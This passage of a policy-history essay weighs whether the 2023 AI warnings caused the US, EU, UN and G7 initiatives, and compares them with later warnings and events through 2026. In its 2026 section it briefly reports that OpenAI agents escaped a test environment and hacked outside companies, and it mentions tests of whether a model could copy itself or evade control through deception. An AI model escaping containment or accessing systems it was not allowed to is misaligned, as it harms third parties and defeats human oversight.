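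Fortune (2023) concluded from Reed's sentence that the film had helped to inspire the order. The sentence supports a weaker claim, because Reed assumed that Biden was already worried. The dates also support the weaker claim. The film came out in July (Modern Diplomacy, *White House says ‘Mission: Impossible’ increased Joe Biden’s concerns about AI*, 2023), and on 21 July the White House said it was already developing an order. By then Biden had been holding meetings on AI for more than three months.

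A senior official named a Tom Cruise film as an influence on the president, and in the same interviews he named neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement. A leader's quotation of the scientists does not prove that they caused a policy, because the same reasoning would give the film similar credit.

Reed's other examples were about everyday deception. Boak and O'Brien reported that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, read bad AI poetry and heard cloned voices. He worried about older people losing money to a caller who sounded like a relative. Reed told POLITICO that the White House worried about homemade biological weapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do".

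Prabhakar, Biden's chief scientific adviser, gave a similar account. In Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be coming ‘fast’* (2023), an August interview, her examples of risks were chatbots that people could coax into explaining how to build a weapon, biased systems, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and the loss of privacy. She said the urgency came "directly from the top". A year later, in Washington AI Network's *Arati Prabhakar, chief White House science advisor, calls for more federal investment* (2024), she was asked about Sam Altman's prediction of superintelligence and called it "the wrong conversation". She was therefore not an obvious person to pass on the extinction statement's message.

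None of these interviews mentions the two texts, which is some evidence that the warnings were not necessary for the American measures. The chance of that omission is perhaps 0.4 if the warnings were necessary, since journalists cut things and officials like to credit their president, and about 0.8 if they were not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, so someone who started at odds of 1 to 3 that the warnings were necessary would move to 1 to 6, or about 14%. The administration's earlier work lowers that probability further.

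### Who wrote the July commitments?

On 4 May the White House hosted Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Biden told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", Fox News reported. Officials gave them a month to suggest rules. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document listing what they might agree to, and on 21 July the White House announced the result as voluntary commitments. When critics called the promises toothless, officials replied that nothing more had been possible in the time.

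The G7 code of conduct's list of extreme dangers probably came from the American commitments. Companies helped to write the American list, and at least one, OpenAI, had begun checking for such dangers before any of the spring's warnings. Its mid-March report on GPT-4 describes how testers from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, examined whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. The pause letter cited the same report two weeks later.

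Some scientists who feared catastrophe therefore probably did influence the commitments, and through them the G7 code, by working with the companies on tests. A public letter was not needed to get self-replication onto the list, because OpenAI's staff already knew the items on it well.

The extinction statement appeared near the end of the companies' month, so it cannot have caused the exercise. At most it made the companies more willing to promise tests for extreme risks, though Altman and Amodei were themselves among its signatories. The pause letter could have encouraged officials to call the meeting, which took place five weeks later. Hinton's announcement came only three days before the meeting, leaving little time to assemble four chief executives.

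Barack Obama may also have helped. TheBlaze, summarising an NBC News report, wrote that he had kept in touch with Reed and two other senior officials, and had laid some of the groundwork for the companies to accept testing. The information comes from aides to Obama and Biden, who had an interest in making both men look far-sighted, but it suggests another way the promises could have come about without a letter.

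### Which parts of the executive order were about catastrophe?

Biden signed the order on 30 October. It runs to 111 pages, most of them on subjects his administration was already working on. He had already used an executive order to address AI in February, when he told agencies to root out bias in automated systems. The table sorts the main provisions by origin and by the kind of danger they address.

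| Provision | Earlier work behind it | Does it address catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the most powerful models must give the government their safety test results | The companies' voluntary commitments of July | Yes |
| Anyone who acquires a very large computing cluster must report its location and power | No direct predecessor, though the chip controls of October 2022 had treated computing power as strategic | Yes |
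| NIST must write standards for testing systems before release | NIST's risk framework of January 2023 | Partly |
| Agencies must develop AI tools that find and fix flaws in critical software | The administration's AI Cyber Challenge | Partly |
| The Commerce Department must write guidance on watermarks and labels | The July commitments | No |
| Agencies must protect privacy, civil rights, consumers and workers | The Blueprint of October 2022 | No |

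The order defined the models subject to its testing duty partly by what they might do. The dangers it listed were help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The last of these is very close to what the signatories of both warnings feared. Until more precise rules existed, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that no publicly known model had reached at the time.

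The duty to report computing clusters is the most specific match with the pause letter, whose signatories had wanted governments to track such clusters. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quoted the requirement to disclose "the existence and location of these clusters". Few members of the public were asking for this in 2023, so the match is better evidence of the letter's influence than a shared interest in watermarks. But specialists in AI policy had been discussing the same idea for years, and some of them worked in or near the government. A drafting note that cited the letter would settle where the clause came from.

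Boak and O'Brien reported that labour and civil rights organisations, by contrast, pressed the White House to address harms people were already suffering, and the American Civil Liberties Union was among those that met officials. POLITICO, as quoted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), saw the order's enormous scope as a way "to paper over the growing tension" between rival factions on AI. Reed said his job was "to lose sleep over both" present and future harms. An order meant to satisfy every faction would include clauses on catastrophe even if only one influential faction wanted them, and the companies, the national security staff and the worried scientists all did.

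If the warnings helped to shape the British summit, they may also have indirectly affected the date of Biden's order. He signed it two days before the summit opened, and Vice-President Kamala Harris was due to attend, so his staff had a good reason to finish it in time for her to have something to show.

Without the warnings, Washington would very probably (a chance of more than 90%) still have produced both the commitments and the order. The chance that the order would have contained noticeably less on catastrophic risk is higher, perhaps 15% to 30%, because its reporting duties closely match the scientists' requests and Biden remembered what the eight scientists had told him.

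### The letter from the European Parliament

In Brussels, twelve MEPs working on the AI Act responded to the pause letter by name in an open letter on 17 April, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They included the two lead negotiators, Dragos Tudorache and Brando Benifei, and came from parties ranging from the Greens to Eurosceptic conservatives.

The MEPs wrote that they "took note" of the Future of Life Institute's letter and shared some of its concerns, but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They agreed with what they called its core message, that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". Few readers of the letter would have called that its core message, since its title and first demand were about a pause. The MEPs took up the letter's concern about AI but not its call for a pause, which Max Tegmark later said was what he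 had hoped for.

The MEPs made two main requests. They called on Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and Biden to convene a "high-level global Summit" to agree on preliminary principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. They also wanted American and European officials to settle an agenda at the next meeting of the Trade and Technology Council, where the two sides discuss such matters. In addition, they asked companies to keep control of the systems they were building, and non-democratic countries to show restraint.

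The MEPs' text is close to smoking-gun evidence that the pause letter contributed to this request. Politicians who wanted a summit for other reasons could have left out a letter that they considered partly alarmist, and citing it exposed them to ridicule. The text is much weaker evidence that the letter was necessary. The MEPs first wrote that the speed of recent progress and the public's sudden access to powerful AI had prompted them "to pause and reflect", and mentioned the scientists only after that. Tudorache called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but described the letter as another signal that the subject needed attention, according to Fox News. His word "another" implies that he had already received other signals.

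One of those signals came from a different group of prominent AI specialists, who called on the EU to widen the AI Act just before the MEPs published, according to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023). Parliament's timetable may also have mattered. The Next Web reported that the responsible committee hoped to agree on its position by 26 April, so the negotiators had reason to seek attention that month whether or not anyone had proposed a pause.

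If the pause letter had never appeared, there is roughly an even chance that the MEPs would still have written a letter that April calling for a world summit. They might have written one about ChatGPT, but parliamentarians drafting a product safety law do not usually call for world summits.

The request led to very little. Von der Leyen and Biden did not convene a summit. Sunak announced his own seven weeks later, and no detailed account of his decision mentions the MEPs. They may have made the idea of a summit more familiar in European capitals, but a stronger claim would require finding their letter in a British briefing paper.

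### The rules that became law

The twelve MEPs also promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" within the AI Act. The earlier drafts show that this promise was not a legislative result of the pause letter, although the two appear on the same page.

The version of the Act that EU member governments agreed in December 2022 already covered general-purpose AI, but it left most of the substance to a later legal act, in which the Commission would decide how the requirements for high-risk systems should apply to general-purpose ones. Parliament's lead negotiators were circulating their own proposed duties for general-purpose AI two weeks before the pause letter. The EU was therefore already moving to regulate general-purpose AI before the warnings, which rules out the claim that they led it to do so.

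The warnings could still have influenced the content of the EU's AI Act. The version Parliament adopted on 14 June would have required makers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Makers of generative systems would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. These duties fit the complaints people had been making about chatbots since the winter. None of them mentions extinction, and a company could comply without considering whether its model might escape control.

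The warnings are more likely to have influenced the December 2023 political agreement on the EU's AI Act than the June text. In December, negotiators added stricter duties for general-purpose models that posed "systemic" risks, and presumed that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belonged in that group. Developers of these models would have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. These duties were closer to the concerns of the scientists, and of the companies' own safety staff, than anything in the earlier text.

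The warnings had been public for months by then, but other things could also have influenced the negotiators. Biden had signed an order with a computing threshold less than six weeks earlier, and 28 countries had signed the Bletchley declaration. France was trying to weaken the rules to protect its start-ups, and OpenAI and other companies had been lobbying on the Act since 2022. Negotiators needed a way to spare smaller developers while still regulating the largest, and a threshold for computing power provided one. There is perhaps a 10% to 20% chance that the warnings were necessary for a separate set of duties, and a less than 5% chance that they were necessary for having rules on general-purpose models at all.

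### Von der Leyen's quotation

In September von der Leyen, whose Commission drafts EU law, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. Campaigners had reason to be pleased, but the speech is weak evidence that the statement caused the initiatives, because she was giving reasons for policies that already existed. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Parliament had voted on it in June 2023, the G7 talks were four months old, and Britain had already announced its summit.

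She did make one newer suggestion in the address, for an international panel of experts on AI's risks and benefits, similar to the one on climate change. This proposal, at least, came after the statement. But people had been suggesting such panels for years, and a leader who wanted one would naturally quote the most famous warning from scientists. If someone had thought there was a 10% chance that she would not have made the proposal without the statement, the speech should not raise that estimate much above 15%.

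### The United Nations

In June 2023, soon after the extinction statement appeared, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the alarm about generative AI was loudest among the developers who had designed it, and urged governments to take the warnings of scientists and experts seriously. Sunak also stressed that the people building the technology were afraid of it. The signatures of company chiefs seem to have impressed both men at least as much as those of professors.

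Guterres's office had proposed an advisory body on AI before ChatGPT existed, so he did not need the warnings to think of it. But UN proposals can wait for years, and many never lead to anything. The warnings might have helped him give this one higher priority. ChatGPT alone could have done the same, because governments suddenly wanted to talk about AI and the UN risked leaving the subject to the G7 and Britain.

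In July the Security Council held its first meeting on AI. Britain held the council's presidency that month and chose the topic, six weeks after announcing its own summit. The session is therefore mostly evidence about British policy, and any influence the warnings had on it probably came through the British government. One of the invited experts, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had signed the extinction statement, but he was already well known in international work on AI ethics and may have been invited for that reason. The members discussed the risks and passed no resolution.

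Guterres announced the members of the advisory body in late October, a week before the Bletchley summit. Besides risks, the body was to consider how AI could help with development, and how poorer countries could share in the benefits and in the decisions. Those were longstanding UN concerns, and a body created because of the extinction statement would probably have had a narrower task.

The UN would probably have created the body without the warnings, and the chance that it would not have is less than 10%. The warnings are more likely to have affected when it was created. Without them, Guterres might have waited for the summit the UN was planning for September 2024, but nobody has published the internal papers that would show whether he considered waiting.

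### Where the warnings appear in the record

The estimates in this table are judgements, and a reader who disagrees by a few percentage points has no reason to change them.

| Action | How officials used the warnings | Chance that it would not have happened without them |
|---|---|---|
| MEPs' call for a summit | Named the pause letter as one reason for the request | About 50% |
| EU rules on general-purpose AI | Had drafted them before the warnings | Below 5% |
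| UN advisory body | Cited the warnings in support of an existing proposal | Below 10% |
| American commitments and executive order | Did not name either text in the main accounts | Below 10% |

The MEPs cited the pause letter when they asked other people to act. UNESCO had already used it to press its member states on AI ethics. Such requests are easy to make because they don't require spending money, offending an industry or passing a law, so a topical letter may be enough to prompt them.

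Von der Leyen and Guterres cited the warnings after their institutions had chosen a course. The citations may still have helped to keep that course popular, and Guterres's came early enough that it could have affected how quickly his staff worked. But as evidence of what caused the initiatives, the citations have the same weakness as Sunak's October speech.

Officials in Washington hardly mentioned the two warnings, yet the executive order has more in common with them than Parliament's June text or the UN body's task does. The order addresses models that evade human control and requires owners of computing clusters to report their clusters. The MEPs had publicly endorsed the pause letter's core message, but two months later they voted for duties on copyright and foreseeable risks. Counting mentions would suggest that the warnings influenced Brussels most and Washington least, but comparing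 the contents of the measures would come closer to reversing that ranking. Even so, the American clauses could have come from the same specialists and companies if nobody had published a letter.

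## What do warnings issued in other years show?

Similar warnings issued in other years, under different conditions, are the nearest substitute for rerunning 2023 without the pause letter and the extinction statement. AI researchers signed public letters in 2015 and 2017, long before ChatGPT, and again in 2025, when chatbots had become ordinary. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed another, a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

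### Mill's two methods

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill described two ways of finding causes by comparing cases. In the method of agreement, a researcher collects cases with the same outcome and looks for the one circumstance they share. If several guests fall ill after a dinner and the oysters are the only dish they all ate, the oysters are the likely cause. In the method of difference, the researcher compares two cases, one with the outcome and one without, that differ in only one other respect. A guest who ate everything except the oysters and stayed well would be stronger evidence that the oysters were to blame than more sick guests who had eaten them.

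If the outcome is defined as an initiative by national leaders on the dangers of advanced AI, it occurred in both 2023 and 2026. Both years also had a technological shock, a collective warning and company chiefs talking to heads of government, so the method of agreement can't single out any of the three. The method of difference does little better, because 2023 differed from 2015 in several ways besides ChatGPT, including eight years of progress in AI, much richer AI companies, the OECD's principles and different leaders. Mill himself thought his methods were unsuited to politics, because no two countries differ only in the one thing a researcher wants to test.

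There are only five episodes and at least as many possible causes, so several explanations will fit equally well. The episodes also influenced one another. The later summits took place partly because the countries at the first, at Bletchley Park, agreed to meet again, and officials who had seen companies sign voluntary promises in 2023 could use such promises again in 2026. Organisers also learn from earlier warnings. The Future of Life Institute was behind four of them, in 2015, 2017, 2023 and 2025, and journalists may find a fourth warning from the same people less newsworthy than the first.

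### Two warnings before ChatGPT

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, and an open letter followed within days. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies extreme risks, reported that more than 70 AI and safety researchers were among the first signatories. Early signatories included Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and all three founders of DeepMind. The online version, the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), now shows 11,251 signatures.

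The signatories wanted research on how to gain AI's benefits while avoiding its "potential pitfalls". In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a letter in AI Magazine, Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015) described this research as timely and said that researchers could start on it at once. It did not require any government to pass a law or call a meeting. The quickest response was a private donation of $10 million for research grants, which Musk announced on 15 January, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

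The main international programmes running when ChatGPT appeared began in 2018 or later, and leaders did not meet about the dangers of advanced AI until 2023. A ministry may still have paid for safety research in 2015 because of the letter. Research budgets from 2015 and 2016 could show whether public funding for AI safety rose. A rise would count as a success for people who had asked for research.

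The institute next held a conference of more than 100 researchers and other thinkers at Asilomar, California, on 5–8 January 2017. It produced 23 principles for AI research, which 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed. Fifteen months later, the House of Lords committee that suggested a global summit in London still regarded AI's real risks as mundane. The diplomats who wrote the OECD principles may have read the Asilomar list, but many other groups were writing AI principles at the time.

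These two cases fit the idea that leaders won't act on a warning without a shock. But they are poor comparisons for 2023, because the warnings differed as well as the circumstances. The 2015 signatories asked for research, and the Asilomar signatories endorsed general principles. Neither group compared AI with nuclear war in a single sentence that a prime minister could quote. Geoffrey Hinton also had not yet changed his mind about how soon machines might become smarter than people.

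### A prohibition that 50,000 people wanted

The Statement on Superintelligence is a better test of what a strong warning can do without a new shock. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms that the Future of Life Institute published it on 22 October 2025, although the institute's press release is now dated March 2026. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it.

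That demand is far more drastic than a six-month pause, and it drew a wider coalition. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, listed Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell alongside evangelical leaders, an adviser to the pope, Prince Harry and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatories, compared with about 32,000 for the pause letter. Most of the best-known political signatories had left office, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; and a retired chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff.

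A poll the institute released on the same day found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Max Tegmark claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. That doesn't follow, since people can dislike the status quo, or have no opinion about it, without opposing a race.

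The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, did not include a prohibition in the AI agreements they announced in the year after the statement. Individual officials may still have welcomed the statement.

The international summits had also moved away from safety, the subject Rishi Sunak chose for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Paris hosted an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and Delhi hosted an AI Impact Summit in February 2026, less than four months after the superintelligence statement. The Indian hosts had probably chosen their theme before October, so the new name doesn't show that they rejected the statement. But it suggests that two and a half years of further warnings had not kept safety at the top of the agenda.

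Some of the work begun at Bletchley continued under the summits' new titles. The scientific report that the countries had commissioned there, with Bengio as chair, came out shortly before the Paris summit. A second edition, which the United States declined to support, came out before the Delhi summit.

### The summer of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and the programmer Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They feared AI systems that would design their own successors faster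 than anyone could understand or control. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make slowing down possible, but did not yet ask any company to slow down.

Governments soon did several things that looked like a response, but they had already begun before the letter.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its Mythos model can find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades |
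| May | President Trump and President Xi discuss AI guardrails in Beijing and sign nothing |
| 2 June | Trump orders agencies to set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for the option of a coordinated global pause |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face |
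| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 25 September | The United States and China announce an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| 29 September | Trump and six technology companies sign the White House accord |
| 20 November | Trump says that he and Xi have agreed on "joint guardrails" |

The first half of this table comes mainly from Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) and from the Internet Governance Project, an academic group that opposes a pause. The entry on the May talks comes from Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The July letter could not have caused those talks or the June order, because they came first. The same is true of the American government's decision to restrict individual models. Nolan reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several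 weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

The letter was also less independent of the companies than the pause letter had been. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language and that he had already talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The scientists who signed it in July 2026 worked for the companies, and some of the companies' chiefs signed too. This makes any influence the scientists had on ministers harder to separate from the companies' influence than in 2023, when a historian could ask whether a minister had listened to Hinton or to Altman.

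Nolan linked the letter to the Hugging Face attack, which would make the letter a mediator of the attack's effects, as the pause letter was of GPT-4's. The attack surely helped to gather signatures. But the letter's central argument predated the attack, since Anthropic had written in June that the world lacked tools to pace AI development deliberately. A similar letter would probably have appeared in 2026 without the attack, perhaps with fewer names.

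### From the dialogue to the accord

On 22 September, eight weeks after the letter, Trump was still defending his hands-off policy and dismissing warnings of doom, according to *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026). His officials were meanwhile discussing guardrails with China, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The administration's public statements are therefore a poor guide to what it was doing that month.

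ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both governments' texts from the following days. The texts match closely, except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel to tell each other about incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that they also wanted to compare ways of testing models before release and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

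The accord of 29 September was a set of voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what people later regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

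Both measures look more like responses to the hacking than to the letter. Governments would want a channel for incidents after learning that AI agents had attacked outside companies. In early December the accord's signatories agreed to controls meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Such access is roughly what had gone wrong in July. The employees had asked for tools to slow AI development across the industry, but neither the accord nor the published texts on the dialogue include any.

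The chance that the dialogue depended on the July letter is probably below 10%, given the talks in May. For the accord, it may be 10% to 20%, because the letter showed Trump that the companies' own staff and leaders would welcome more oversight. These estimates cover only the letter. The accord would have been much less likely if Altman, Amodei and everyone else in the industry had kept quiet all year, because it needed companies that were willing to sign.

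By November Trump had gone further, announcing after he met Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would set up joint guardrails because superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details or timetable. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi also called for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

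Other pressures had built up since September. Banks, airlines and federal agencies suffered outages as technicians patched flaws that AI had found, and Trump replaced his cyber director. Democrats, who accused the administration of deferring to technology companies, had won control of Congress starting in January (Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*). Any of these could explain a change of tone better than a four-month-old letter.

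The accord at least has deadlines. The six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. They would "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. If they miss these deadlines, the accord will resemble the G7's promises to keep talking more than Biden's binding order.

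### Did it depend on who was in office?

A simpler explanation for the differences between the years is that some leaders care about AI risks and others don't. Biden and Sunak took the subject seriously in 2023, but both had left office before the superintelligence statement appeared in 2025. Trump thought regulation would help China. If this is right, the statement failed because of who was in office, and we can't infer from its failure what warnings achieved in 2023.

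The leadership explanation is partly right. American policy on developers' safety tests went from a legal duty under Biden to voluntary promises under Trump, whose administration also withheld support from the scientific report. But leadership explains the summits less well. The Paris meeting took place only weeks after Trump returned to power, so the French hosts had almost certainly chosen "action" over "safety" while Biden was still president. France also wanted to protect its start-ups.

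Leaders also changed course while in office. Within two months in 2023, Sunak went from a hands-off white paper to wanting a world summit. Trump rejected guardrails in September 2026 and announced some in November. A change of leader cannot explain either shift. When the 2015 letter appeared, Barack Obama was president and Biden was vice president, but no summit or executive order like those of 2023 followed, so a sympathetic administration was not enough to produce them.

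The leader seems to affect the form of an initiative more than whether there is one. Trump's November announcement is a weak example, though, because it gave no details of the guardrails, which may never be put in place, and because the election had just changed the politics around him.

### The year that is missing

The comparison suggests that warnings on their own have rarely led national leaders to act on the dangers of advanced AI. It doesn't establish that the warnings of 2023 added nothing to the effect of ChatGPT. The table shows why, by setting out what we would expect if leaders act only when a shock and a collective warning coincide, and what we would expect if a shock is enough.

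| Period | New shock? | Collective warning? | If leaders need both | If a shock is enough | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 and 2017 | No | Yes | Nothing | Nothing | No leaders' initiative |
| Spring to autumn 2023 | Yes | Yes | Initiative | Initiative | Hiroshima process, Bletchley summit, Biden's order |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | No | Yes | Nothing | Nothing | No leaders' initiative to match the demand |
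| July to December 2026 | Yes | Yes | Initiative | Initiative | Dialogue, accord, promised guardrails |
| Not clearly observed | Yes | No | Nothing | Initiative | Unknown |

Both theories predict the same outcome in each of the first four rows, so those rows don't favor either theory. Only a shock without a warning could distinguish between them, and the 17 weeks between ChatGPT's release and the pause letter were too short to do that.

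The spring of 2026 is a better test. Mythos became public in April, and Trump signed his order on 2 June, eight weeks before the employees' letter. The chance of such an order that spring might be 30% if leaders need a collective warning as well as a shock, and might be 70% if a shock is enough. Someone who had thought the two theories equally likely would then put the probability that leaders need both at 30%.

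Even that case doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the shock from that of warnings. Anthropic warned about Mythos's abilities when it announced them, and officials remembered the letters of earlier years. The result is also hard to apply to 2023. Mythos could break into computers, and a president could see why that was dangerous without a scientist's help. ChatGPT's dangers were much less obvious to the people using it, so scientists may have had more to add in 2023 than they did three years later.
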